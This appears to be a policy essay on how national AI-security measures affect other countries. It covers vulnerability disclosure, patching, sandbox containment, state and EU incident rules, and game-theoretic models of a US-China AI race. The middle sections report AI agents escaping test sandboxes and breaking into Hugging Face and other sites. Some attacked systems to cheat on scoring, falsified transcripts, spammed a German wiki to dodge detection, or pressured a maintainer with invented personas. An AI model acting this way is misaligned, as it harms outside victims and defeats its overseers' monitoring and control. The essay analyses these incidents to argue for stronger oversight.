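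The NSA built a hacking tool called EternalBlue around a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The Washington Post reported that the agency used it for more than five years. Then a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained it. Microsoft, which the NSA had reportedly warned, published a patch on 14 March 2017, and the group released the tool to the public a month later. On 12 May, attackers used it in WannaCry, a worm that locked computer files and demanded payment. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It disrupted at least 81 of England's 236 health trusts, which the National Audit Office estimated had cancelled over 19,000 appointments. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea.

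The patch had been out for 59 days, so the NSA's secrecy wasn't the only cause. Computers that had installed it were safe from the worm. The agency's defenders can also argue that it used the tool to gather valuable intelligence and warned Microsoft in time. But an earlier warning would have given hospitals years to install the patch instead of two months. For the older Windows XP, Microsoft at first gave the patch only to customers who paid for extended support, and released it to everyone after the worm had begun to spread.

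AI weakens the case for keeping flaws secret. If AI raises criminals' chance of finding the flaw in the example from 20% to 50%, the expected damage at home rises to 50, more than the 30 that the secret is worth. The government should then report the flaw even if it cares only about its own country. Four teams found the same PHP flaws, which suggests that the chance of discovery is rising, at least for software that many people examine. It may not be rising much for obscure military equipment, where a government could still expect to keep a flaw secret for years.

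### Designing a national repair programme

A government that wants to help other countries should send its software repairs to a program's maintainers rather than fix only its own copy. This usually takes little extra effort, and it saves the government from redoing the repair every time the maintainers publish a new version.

It should also pay for checking and fixing flaws, not only for finding them. The security company Trail of Bits reports flaws in open-source projects and also writes fixes. Maintainers had accepted fixes for 466 of its 2,036 reports, or 23%, and another 213 fixes were waiting for approval. Cornelißen runs a much smaller project that checks every finding and sends maintainers evidence they can reproduce. Maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. The projects and flaws differ from Glasswing's, so neither figure is a fair comparison, but both suggest that maintainers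 fix more flaws when someone else has done part of the work.

Money for maintainers is necessary but not always enough. The PHP Foundation (2026) announced in May that it was setting up a security team with a grant from Alpha-Omega, a fund for open-source security. One of the October flaws had been waiting for a fix since 2024, and it became the top priority only after the August report. The foundation has since changed its procedures so that its leaders hear sooner when a difficult decision is holding up a fix. It also wants companies that use PHP to pay for PHP's security, but each would prefer that the others pay. A government whose country has many PHP websites may have enough at stake to pay alone, as Germany did for the audit.

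The same government could pay to extend a critical patch to old versions that maintainers no longer support. This would help some of its own hospitals and companies, and would help poorer operators abroad even more because they are least able to replace old systems. But some operators would then put off upgrading even longer, so extending patches makes most sense in rare emergencies like the one in October.

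Competition between countries may discourage governments from publishing fixes. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that a country which copes better than its rivals with AI accidents and attacks could overtake one that develops advanced AI first. That is a good reason to train staff and install updates quickly at home, but a weaker reason to publish a fix, which would also protect a rival's power stations. Still, a government can't publish a fix for its own hospitals and its allies without giving it to rivals too, and a country with many computers to protect will usually gain more from the repair than it loses by sharing it.

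Early notice takes the fewest resources of these measures. A national cyber agency could tell its counterparts abroad when a patch will be released, then publish simple instructions in several languages when it comes out. It should make its own government's ministries wait for the same release, so that no early update reveals the flaw while other countries are still waiting for the patch.

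## Measures that keep AI systems under control at home

Repairing software also limits the damage when the intruder is an AI system that escaped from its developer. Such a model can do harm abroad without being stolen if it reaches the internet from the computers on which the developer trains or tests it. Containment means preventing that escape, usually by running the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment with little or no access to anything outside.

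A developer that contains its models badly pays for only part of the harm. Suppose an escape would do 1,000 of damage worldwide. The developer would lose 50 of that, and its country as a whole would lose 300. A safeguard cuts the chance of an escape in a given year from 10% to 2%, so it is worth 8% of whichever loss one counts:

| Whose losses count | Loss from an escape | Value of the safeguard | Worth buying for 15? | Worth buying for 40? |
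|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's | 50 | 4 | No | No |
| The home country's | 300 | 24 | Yes | No |
| The world's | 1,000 | 80 | Yes | Yes |

If a safeguard costs 15, the developer wouldn't buy it, but the home government has its own reason to require it, and foreigners benefit for free. If it costs 40, nobody in the home country has a reason to pay, so foreigners get the safeguard only if they can put pressure on the developer. The real shares of the harm are hard to predict, because where an escaped agent goes depends on its task.

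### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack when its agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had left off some of the safeguards that its customers' models have, and relied on the sandbox to contain them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got out through previously unknown software flaws and ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. They took a limited amount of private data and later broke into part of OpenAI's research network.

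OpenAI let outside researchers examine the agents' messages and reasoning. The researchers found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test's scoring software worked. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents tasks that were impossible to solve, and they were looking for a way to cheat. Most already had an answer that the software would have accepted, so the break-in didn't raise their scores. Some agents noted that Hugging Face was outside their task but attacked it anyway, while a few refused to take part.

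The Record reported that Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models, which people in many countries download and run. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in an update that the agents also used four accounts on four other online services. When Hugging Face's security team tried to analyse the attack with leading AI models, the models' safety filters blocked some of the work, so the team used open models instead.

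OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. But the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't realise what was happening, and testing resumed. OpenAI was already monitoring the written reasoning of many of its models for misbehaviour, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

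### Other developers and testers

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, starting in April. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake had left them connected, and they mostly assumed that the real systems were part of the exercise. One model realised that its target was real but continued.

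Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May in much the same way. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that both developers used the same outside testing company, Irregular, and that the same weakness there was behind incidents at other labs. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) describes a similar case at Meta, also involving an outside tester's mistake. A shared supplier can therefore spread a containment failure between competitors, and correcting that failure once protects people from all of their models.

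The clearest foreign victim was a 25-year-old German website for programmers. *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (Benton, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents that should only have been able to read the site made more than 18,000 posts on it, swapping answers and ways to avoid detection. The agents resisted the moderator's attempts to remove the posts, and the site was unavailable afterwards, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website*. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI knew about the incident for weeks and confirmed it only after Reuters reported it. Researchers later said the agents had reached at least 12 more websites.

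A Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, also left a sandbox while an American company, Frontier Security, was testing it, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say*. It only looked up answers, and eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* reports that it attacked nobody. But K3 is an open-weight model, so better containment at Moonshot would not contain the copies that other people run.

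| Model | How it got online | Whom it affected | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's, July | Broke out of the sandbox | Hugging Face and users of other services | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| OpenAI's, from about May | Got around a read-only limit | A German website | Reuters |
| Anthropic's, from April | Tester's access left on by mistake | Three organisations | Anthropic |
| Google's, May | Tester's access left on by mistake | Three companies | The Wall Street Journal, then Google |
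| Moonshot's, by September | Got around the sandbox | Nobody attacked | Frontier Security |

None of these reports came from a Chinese developer. Chinese companies may have had fewer incidents, looked for them less, or chosen not to disclose them, and outsiders can't tell which.

### OpenAI's pauses and safeguards

In August, OpenAI announced it had paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks. Fortune (2026) called it the company's first such pause for safety reasons. OpenAI said its new safeguards weren't a direct reaction to Hugging Face alone. It had also rated an unreleased model, Astra, a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and its policy required a pause at that level. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

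A pause protects people everywhere only while it lasts, but the safeguards OpenAI adds during it can protect them for longer. By late August, OpenAI required monitoring of its stronger models' reasoning whenever they used tools in training or testing. Staff had to stop the work if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert was a false alarm. By November, frontier training had no live internet access, and a central system could cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The September incident suggests that the first round of safeguards wasn't enough.

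These were a company's decisions, not national measures, and the company can reverse them. They are also expensive. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that Anthropic had argued days earlier that its safeguards were good enough that it did not need to slow down. As with the most expensive protections for model weights, a government can keep careful developers from falling behind domestic competitors by requiring all of them to do the same monitoring.

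Each developer that reduces its own risk of a serious escape lowers the overall risk, whatever the others do. Suppose five developers each have a 10% chance of a serious escape in a year. The chance of at least one escape is then 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). If one developer cuts its own chance to 2%, the chance of at least one escape falls to 36%. If all five do, it falls to 10%. A country with three of the five can therefore reduce the risk a good deal without waiting for the rest.

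### Government testing

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests other countries' models and shares its methods with outside testers. It publishes many of its findings, so governments without their own laboratories can learn what new models can do. It also develops testing software that others use. Kimi K3 escaped from a sandbox AISI designed and got online, which Frontier Security hadn't meant to allow. Other users of the software can now check their own settings.

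AISI's tests have also put outsiders at risk. Its *Incident Report* describes a hacking test in July in which AISI deliberately gave agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters. In 10 of 122 runs, the agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but admits that several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on human vigilance.

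AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of noticing. It now requires staff to justify internet access for each test and is adding monitoring that can block an agent while it is running. A country that opens its own testing institute should copy these precautions, because tests of dangerous abilities can go wrong in government laboratories as well as in companies.

The American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is less useful to foreigners who want to know its findings, because the federal testing framework was still secret in mid-October. They still benefit if the tests keep a badly controlled model off the market, but they can't check whether this happens.

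A review before release would probably not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. The model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and the break-in happened during a safety test. To protect outsiders from a model like that, a government has to inspect the developer's containment before testing or training begins.

### Reporting laws in three American states

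Three American states have passed laws that require large developers to report serious incidents. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) sets out the main terms. California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and gives developers 15 days to report. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and gives them 72 hours. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California and $1 million for a first violation in New York. Illinois's law is similar and also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

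An audit could help foreigners more than an incident report, because it may find weak containment before anything escapes. A report can only prevent later incidents, and only if it reaches someone who can act on it. As passed in 2025, SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests. It lets the state share them with the federal government and other state agencies, but doesn't mention foreign governments. The owner of a website in Germany might therefore never hear of a report about an attack on the site. Any US warning to China would depend on a separate incident channel between the two governments.

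The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. SB 53 covers four kinds, and three of them require death, injury or a realised catastrophe. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and outside a test designed to provoke the deception. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated from the Hugging Face incident, which looks like the fourth kind. But OpenAI's lawyers could argue that cheating on a test doesn't show a higher risk of catastrophe. The German website incident fits the definition even less well. A law that aimed to protect outsiders would require a report whenever a model enters somebody else's system without permission.

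Deadlines also limit what a report can contain. METR wants independent researchers to find out why a model misbehaved, including whether particular training runs caused it. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. A sensible law would require a short warning within days, so that other developers can check their own systems, and an explanation later.

### The European Union's powers

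The European Union's AI Act covers companies that offer models in the EU, even if they train them elsewhere. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, so the EU can threaten a large American developer with a much larger fine than New York can.

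Developers of the most powerful models must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". OpenAI filed a report on the German website, but the Commission didn't say when it received the report. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, wants the office to examine models itself instead of relying on what companies report. An Irish colleague, Michael McNamara, points out that the office needs more staff to do that.

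In October, the EU AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about the summer's break-ins. It had judged the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could begin in December or January, but as of 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

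The Act exempts research, and both companies' models were in testing when they broke out. Some lawyers therefore doubt that the Commission has any power over these incidents. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. If the Commission loses that argument, the EU will be able to regulate only the models that Europeans buy, even though unreleased models may break into European computers.

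### How rules travel

A country that requires better containment protects foreigners directly, because a model that stays in its sandbox in California can't attack anyone in Germany. Other rules protect foreigners only if they spread. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, described one way this happens in a 2012 article and her 2020 book *The Brussels Effect*. The EU is such a large market that many companies follow its rules everywhere instead of making a separate version for Europe. Other governments may then copy the rules, sometimes because companies that already follow them want their local competitors to do the same.

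Bradford expects companies to apply EU rules everywhere if the EU market is too valuable to leave and the regulator is strict and able to enforce its rules. The rules must also apply to something that can't easily move away, such as European consumers, and making two versions of a product must cost more than making one.

The last condition determines which AI rules spread abroad. Training a frontier model costs so much that no developer wants to repeat it for one market. If the EU requires a safer training method, developers will probably release the safer model everywhere. But a developer can cheaply switch off a feature, add a warning or delay a launch in a single country. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, predicted on similar grounds that parts of the EU's AI rules would spread through both companies and other governments.

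The evidence that domestic AI rules help people in other countries is mixed so far. In March 2023, Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about a month. Before restoring it, OpenAI gave users everywhere a way to keep their conversations out of training, but it introduced an age check only for Italians. Italy's order seems to have helped users elsewhere through the first change, though OpenAI said it had already been working on that feature for months. In 2025, several leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, while Meta refused. These signatories had already published their own safety policies, so the code can't be the only reason they have them.

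Companies have also kept products out of Europe. In 2024, Meta withheld from the EU a model that could process images, blaming unpredictable regulation, and in 2025 the licence for its Llama 4 models excluded people and companies based there. Apple delayed its AI features for European iPhones until 2025 because of a competition law rather than a safety law. In these cases, people elsewhere got the unaltered product, so the rules did not benefit them.

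Withholding an AI model from the EU market doesn't protect Europeans from loss of control, because a model that escapes from a laboratory in California can harm them whether or not they could buy it. Withholding it is also counterproductive, because the EU loses influence over a developer that no longer sells there.

The evidence that governments have copied each other is clearer than the evidence that companies have changed their products. New York's governor said the state's law built on California's, and Illinois followed within months. A state that follows others can also go further, as Illinois did by requiring audits. To pass, a developer has to fix the weaknesses the audit finds, and it can't limit those fixes to Illinois.

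### Does disclosure punish honest developers?

Reporting failures can make everyone safer, but the developer that reports one faces the consequences and may show attackers where it is weak. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) compares this to a prisoner's dilemma. OpenAI's experience supports this comparison. In August, 15 state attorneys general wrote to demand more details about the Hugging Face incident, and CyberScoop reports that Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena. California sued the company in November, claiming that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable. Even METR says it considered the risk of discouraging companies from future investigations when it made judgement calls about its report, though it stands by its conclusions.

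Others benefited greatly, though. Without OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic might not have searched its records when it did. The two victims it initially reached hadn't noticed the break-ins and could have kept using systems whose passwords an outsider had already taken. Irregular told the other developers about the problem in late July. OpenAI also told the software's maker about the flaws its agents had exploited, so the maker's other customers could get fixes.

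A legal duty to report makes honesty less of a disadvantage, since competitors have to report too. It works only if hiding an incident costs more than admitting it. Suppose admitting an incident costs a developer $50 million in lawsuits and lost business, and there is a 30% chance that a hidden one comes out. If the fine for hiding it is $1 million, hiding it costs $15.3 million on average (0.3 × $51 million), so the developer keeps quiet. The fine would have to be more than about $117 million to make reporting cheaper. New York's fine is far below that, but the EU's could reach it for any company with a turnover above roughly $3.9 billion. Smaller fines could sometimes be enough, because a cover-up may also cost the company customers and make a court less forgiving.

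Governments could also reduce the penalties developers face when they report their own violations. American aviation regulators generally waive penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations, but not for accidents or crimes. An AI regulator could do the same for a developer that reports quickly and helps the victims, who could still sue for their losses.

The danger from attackers is easier to manage because, as with software flaws, a useful warning can leave out the method. Other developers mainly need to know which kind of test failed and what to check. Anthropic didn't name the organisations its models had entered, and AISI told GitHub, the platform its agents had misused, before publishing anything.

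### Will developers move somewhere laxer?

If one country makes containment expensive, developers could train their models elsewhere. Foreigners would then be worse off, since the new host might supervise the developers less and have fewer people able to respond to an escape.

Moving is hard for a frontier developer because it needs many advanced chips, a large supply of electricity and a few hundred scarce researchers, and few places offer all of these. A developer that moves must still meet its EU obligations if it wants European customers. In 2024, OpenAI warned that a proposed California safety bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The governor vetoed it. A much milder law, SB 53, has been in force for almost a year, and OpenAI and Anthropic are still based in San Francisco. This is only weak evidence that developers would stay under stricter rules, because publishing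 a safety policy and reporting incidents, as SB 53 requires, cost far less than isolating every training run.

However, a developer could escape a rule without moving its headquarters. It could send only its riskiest tests to a contractor in another country. The home government can prevent this by making the developer responsible for its contractors wherever they work, which would also have covered the mistakes at Irregular. The developer could also train an internal model that it never sells. To cover such models, the government can apply its rules to all sufficiently capable models the company trains, whether or not it sells them.

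More likely, the careful developer stays where it is, spends more on monitoring and gradually loses its lead to a less careful one abroad. How much of its lead it loses depends on how much the safety measures cost. Reviewing test logs and checking that a sandbox is offline cost little compared with training a frontier model, so a country can require them without helping a rival much. Long pauses cost far more, and a government that fears losing a race will be reluctant to require them unless its rivals accept them too.

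## When a shared threat makes cooperation worthwhile for rivals

A government may hesitate to slow its own AI developers because a less careful rival could take the lead. The rival may hesitate for the same reason, even if both governments think the race is dangerous. In a RAND paper, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) worked out when two such countries would race and when they could both hold back. They had the United States and China in mind. The race is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks.

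### The race game

Each country chooses once, without knowing the other's choice. It can develop AGI carefully, or it can race, which means taking resources away from safety to go faster. Exactly one country gets AGI first. The winner receives *A*, and the loser receives *B*, which is still worth something because the loser can adopt the technology later.

If both countries make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one races, the careful country wins with probability *x*, which is less than half. If either country races, both suffer harm *c*, which covers disasters such as loss of control, terrorists getting new weapons, or a war between great powers.

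Suppose that *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3. Two careful countries can each expect 60 (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20). A country that races alone can expect 76 before the cost (0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20), so racing gains it 16. In general, the gain from racing is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). What happens next depends on whether *c* is smaller or larger than that gain:

| | Payoffs if *c* = 10 | Payoffs if *c* = 25 |
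|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 60 each | 60 each |
| One careful, one racing | Careful 34, racing 66 | Careful 19, racing 51 |
| Both racing | 50 each | 35 each |

With a cost of 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the other country is careful, a country gets 66 by racing and 60 by being careful. If the other country races, it gets 50 by racing and 34 by being careful. Both therefore race and get 50 each, though each would get 60 if both were careful. Promising each other to be careful wouldn't help, because each would gain by breaking its promise.

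With a cost of 25, the countries are in a coordination game. A country whose rival is careful would now get 51 by racing, less than the 60 it would get by being careful. But a country whose rival races still does better by racing, since it would get only 19 by being careful. Mutual care and mutual racing are both stable, so the countries could get stuck in mutual racing, the worse outcome.

Both governments must therefore fear a disaster and be fairly confident that the other will hold back. With these payoffs, being careful is the better choice only if the chance that the rival will be careful is above 16/*c*. That threshold is 94% when the cost is 17, 64% when it is 25, and 32% when it is 50. A government that can check on its rival may reach that level of confidence when one that relies on speeches can't, which is why Abraham and colleagues consider verification so important.

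Whether rivals cooperate depends on the prize as much as the danger. If *A* were 200, the gain from racing would be 36, and a cost of 25 would no longer deter either country. If *A* kept its original value but the loser could expect 60 instead of 20, perhaps because the winner had credibly promised to share medicines and cheap computing, the gain would fall to 8, and a cost of 10 would be enough to make mutual care stable. Two countries can therefore make cooperation more stable by improving the loser's outcome, even if their views of the danger stay the same.

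### Can one careful country help?

In this game, a country can't protect anyone by being careful alone. If its rival races, both countries suffer the full harm, whichever of them wins. Being careful then only lowers the country's chance of winning, so its payoff is 16 higher if it races too, however large the harm is. The countries could keep racing even if the harm were human extinction.

That assumption is reasonable if the danger comes from the race itself. If each government fears that the other is about to win, they may go to war before either has AGI. The assumption is less reasonable if the danger comes from the AGI that the winner builds, because both countries would then avoid the harm if the winner were careful.

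The following variation is not in the RAND paper. Suppose that both countries pay the cost only if a country that raced wins. When one races and the other is careful, the chance of paying it is then 70% instead of 100%:

| | *c* = 10 | *c* = 25 | *c* = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 60 each | 60 each | 60 each |
| One careful, one racing | Careful 37, racing 69 | Careful 26.5, racing 58.5 | Careful 2, racing 34 |
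| Both racing | 50 each | 35 each | 0 each |

At a cost of 60, a country whose rival races gets 2 by being careful and 0 by racing. Being careful is then the better choice whatever the rival does, so neither country needs an agreement. This happens once *xc* exceeds (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), which here means a cost above 53.3. But the variation also raises the cost above which mutual care is stable, from 16 in the original game to 22.9, because a country that races alone now has a 30% chance of escaping the cost.

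The truth probably lies between the two versions. A careful winner gains little safety if the loser finishes its own rushed AGI a few months later and releases it. But two racing countries may be more likely to cause a disaster than one, as Abraham and colleagues acknowledge. For loss of control, one country's better containment lowers the total risk even if its rival does nothing, so the original game seems to understate what a country can achieve alone, though it describes the risk of war better.

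### Choosing again and again

Governments make this choice repeatedly. Abraham and colleagues also describe a longer game in which the countries choose again each round and AGI may arrive in any round. Until it does, both countries benefit from ordinary progress in AI. It is easier for both to keep developing AI carefully if doing so brings large benefits in the meantime and AGI is probably many rounds away, because a country that races would then risk years of those benefits for a better chance of reaching AGI first.

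Each country can also agree to be careful as long as the other is, and threaten to race permanently if it catches the other racing. In the paper's formula, this threat deters cheating if *c* is greater than the gain from racing multiplied by the chance that AGI arrives before the cheating is discovered. This assumes that ordinary progress brings the same benefit whatever the countries do. If the gain is 16 and *c* is 10, cheating is worthwhile only if that chance is above 62.5%. Even countries in a prisoner's dilemma can therefore hold back if they would notice cheating quickly.

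The threat of punishment for cheating gets weaker as AGI gets closer. If cheating takes one year to discover, a government that cheats will almost certainly be punished when AGI is twenty years away, but may well win before it is punished when AGI is one year away. If two governments wait for clear evidence before they negotiate, that evidence may arrive when their threats no longer deter much cheating.

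Root (2026) is more pessimistic in another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. Root starts with a game in which the United States and China would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other. Root then adds new "wonder weapons", repeated choices and the possibility of striking first, and finds that each makes the rivalry worse, so repetition helps only under some assumptions. But when Root includes dangers that accumulate for everyone, such as misuse and proliferation, the countries may have reason to cooperate on keeping the technology from spreading.

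### What rivals know, and how many there are

In the RAND game, both countries see the same danger. Suppose instead that the United States puts the cost at 25 and China puts it at 10, and that each knows what the other thinks. China will race whatever the United States does. The United States, knowing this, races as well, because a payoff of 35 is better than 19. Both could also end up racing if each put the cost at 25 but thought the other put it at 10. A government that takes a danger seriously should therefore want its rival to know that it does, and why.

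Telling a rival how strong one's models are could be dangerous, however. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that can skimp on safety to finish first. In their model, a disaster became more likely when the teams knew more about one another's abilities, or even about their own, because a team that knows it is just behind can see that dropping a few precautions might put it in front. More teams and more hostility between them could also raise the danger.

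Changing what rivals know can also promote cooperation in technology races, according to work by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager (2024) that Abraham and colleagues cite. The effect probably depends on what the rivals learn. A report with evidence that an agent escaped may raise a rival's estimate of *c*, while a report that a new model is six months ahead mainly gives it a reason to hurry.

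Safety measures that slow developers less would also make cooperation easier. If care slowed a developer only slightly, a careful country might win 45% of the time against a racer instead of 30%. The gain from racing would fall from 16 to 4 (0.05 × 80), and mutual care would be stable even if racing brought a loss of only 10. Research that makes monitoring less burdensome could therefore partly substitute for a treaty, provided that both countries' developers can use it.

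Cooperation is harder with more countries. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, reviews models in which the gain from defecting and the total harm it does are both fixed, and each actor bears an equal share of the harm. Suppose the gain is 16 and the harm is 100. With two countries, a defector would suffer 50 of the harm itself, so it holds back. With six, it would suffer nearly 17, which still slightly outweighs the gain. With seven, it would suffer about 14, so it is better off defecting. The United States and China are much larger than most countries and would bear more than an equal share, but the arithmetic suggests that they would find it easier to agree now than after five other countries had caught up.

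### Three threats compared

AI poses several threats to the two countries, and their reasons to cooperate depend on the threat. A criminal or terrorist group may use AI to attack them, an AI system may escape its developer's control, or one of the governments may use AI to attack the other.

| | Attacks by non-state actors | Loss of control | Attacks by the rival state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are both countries exposed? | Yes, though some criminals spare one of them | Yes, wherever the model comes from | Each fears what the other wants to keep |
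| Does cooperation change who is ahead? | Usually a little | Little for cheap precautions, a lot for long pauses | A lot |
| Can each see what the other does? | Partly | Poorly | Very poorly |
| How many actors matter? | Few leading developers, very many attackers | Few developers, until open models catch up | Two |
| Likely game | Often worth acting alone; otherwise coordination | Coordination if both think the danger is great | Prisoner's dilemma |

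Rivals may turn down a bargain that benefits them both because they care about who is ahead. Suppose that country 1 loses 30 a year to criminals using AI and country 2 loses 50, and that a joint effort costing each country 5 would halve both losses. Country 1 would gain 10 (15 − 5) and country 2 would gain 20 (25 − 5). If country 1 counts every 10 that its rival gains as a loss of 2 to itself, the effort is still worth 6 to it (10 − 4). If it counts every 10 as a loss of 5, the effort is worth nothing to it (10 − 10). The more a government expects to fight its rival one day, the more it will mind the rival's gains.

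The risk of giving a rival an advantage matters least when the threat is an attack by a non-state actor. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to let one nuclear power disarm another. He is more worried that it will let individuals and small groups build biological, chemical or radiological weapons. Such a group would threaten both the United States and China, and neither country would gain much of an advantage over the other by cooperating to stop it.

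Officials and researchers have started to discuss such cooperation. Hass and Chan report that before the US and Chinese presidents met in May 2026, US Treasury officials publicly mentioned cooperation on "security and threats from nonstate actors". Brookings, an American think tank, has run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security with Tsinghua University in Beijing since 2019. In a set of essays, American and Chinese participants consider whether their countries could coordinate against misuse of AI by nonstate actors. They also ask whether two countries would be enough, or whether others would need help to build their own defences.

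Cooperation between only two governments probably wouldn't be enough for long, since neither can control a model once its weights are public. A government may also tolerate a criminal gang that attacks only foreigners, or find it useful. Two governments therefore have a much better reason to cooperate against a group that has attacked both of them than against "cybercrime" in general, so an analyst should ask who the attackers' victims have been.

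Both countries are at risk if either loses control of an AI system, but their ability to cooperate depends largely on what they would have to do. If a precaution requires little sacrifice, a country can take it without its rival's agreement. Before starting a six-month pause, though, a government would want to verify that its rival had paused too. This is hard because outsiders can see little of the training inside a guarded data centre. A developer can also hide an AI system's escape if nobody else noticed it.

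When the rival state is the attacker, the two countries' incentives mostly conflict. Any limit that makes one country safer takes a weapon from the other, and neither can easily check that the other has given it up. In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that nuclear weapons need special facilities that outsiders can observe, whereas military and civilian AI are often identical. Inspectors would need access to both military and commercial secrets to verify a limit. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies instead agree on standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware, that would make military AI recognisable.

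Two rivals would both lose from a war that started by mistake. Karl Mueller points out that a government may attack because it believes, rightly or wrongly, that its rival is about to gain a decisive weapon. If Fearon is right that AGI won't let a country win a nuclear war, each government benefits when the other understands this.

It can also be hard to tell who is behind an attack. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own. If they had broken into a Chinese ministry instead, Beijing could reasonably have taken it for an American attack. Rivals that see no reason to limit their cyber weapons may still want a quick way to tell each other that an attack is an accident, though each would have to consider whether the other was lying.

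RAND researchers Michael Chase and William Marcellino studied the incentives of the United States and China in a 2025 paper. According to RAND's *Reducing AI Risks* (2025), a newsletter that appears to summarise the paper, AGI could increase the risk of conflict but also give both countries reasons to reduce that risk. Some cooperation would probably make both better able to avoid outcomes that neither wants. Cooperation won't happen by itself, and Chase and Marcellino call for a deliberate diplomatic effort to begin at once. This fits a coordination game, in which two countries may race because they haven't agreed not to, even though both have good reason to be careful.

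### Do both governments see the danger?

Nobody can observe what a government privately thinks *c* is, so the best available evidence is what its officials and official publications say and what it is willing to give up.

In 2023, the United States and China joined 26 other countries and the European Union in signing the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of possible "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects this and many other public statements from the two countries. For example, a Chinese standards committee told providers to be cautious with models that can deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. Four US senators from both parties warned that AI could help people develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons.

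Wasil and Durgin looked specifically for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection can't show how common such views were. They also found that the two countries define AI security somewhat differently. The Chinese committee listed content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system among the main security risks. American officials who agree to work with China on "AI security" may therefore be agreeing to something they don't want.

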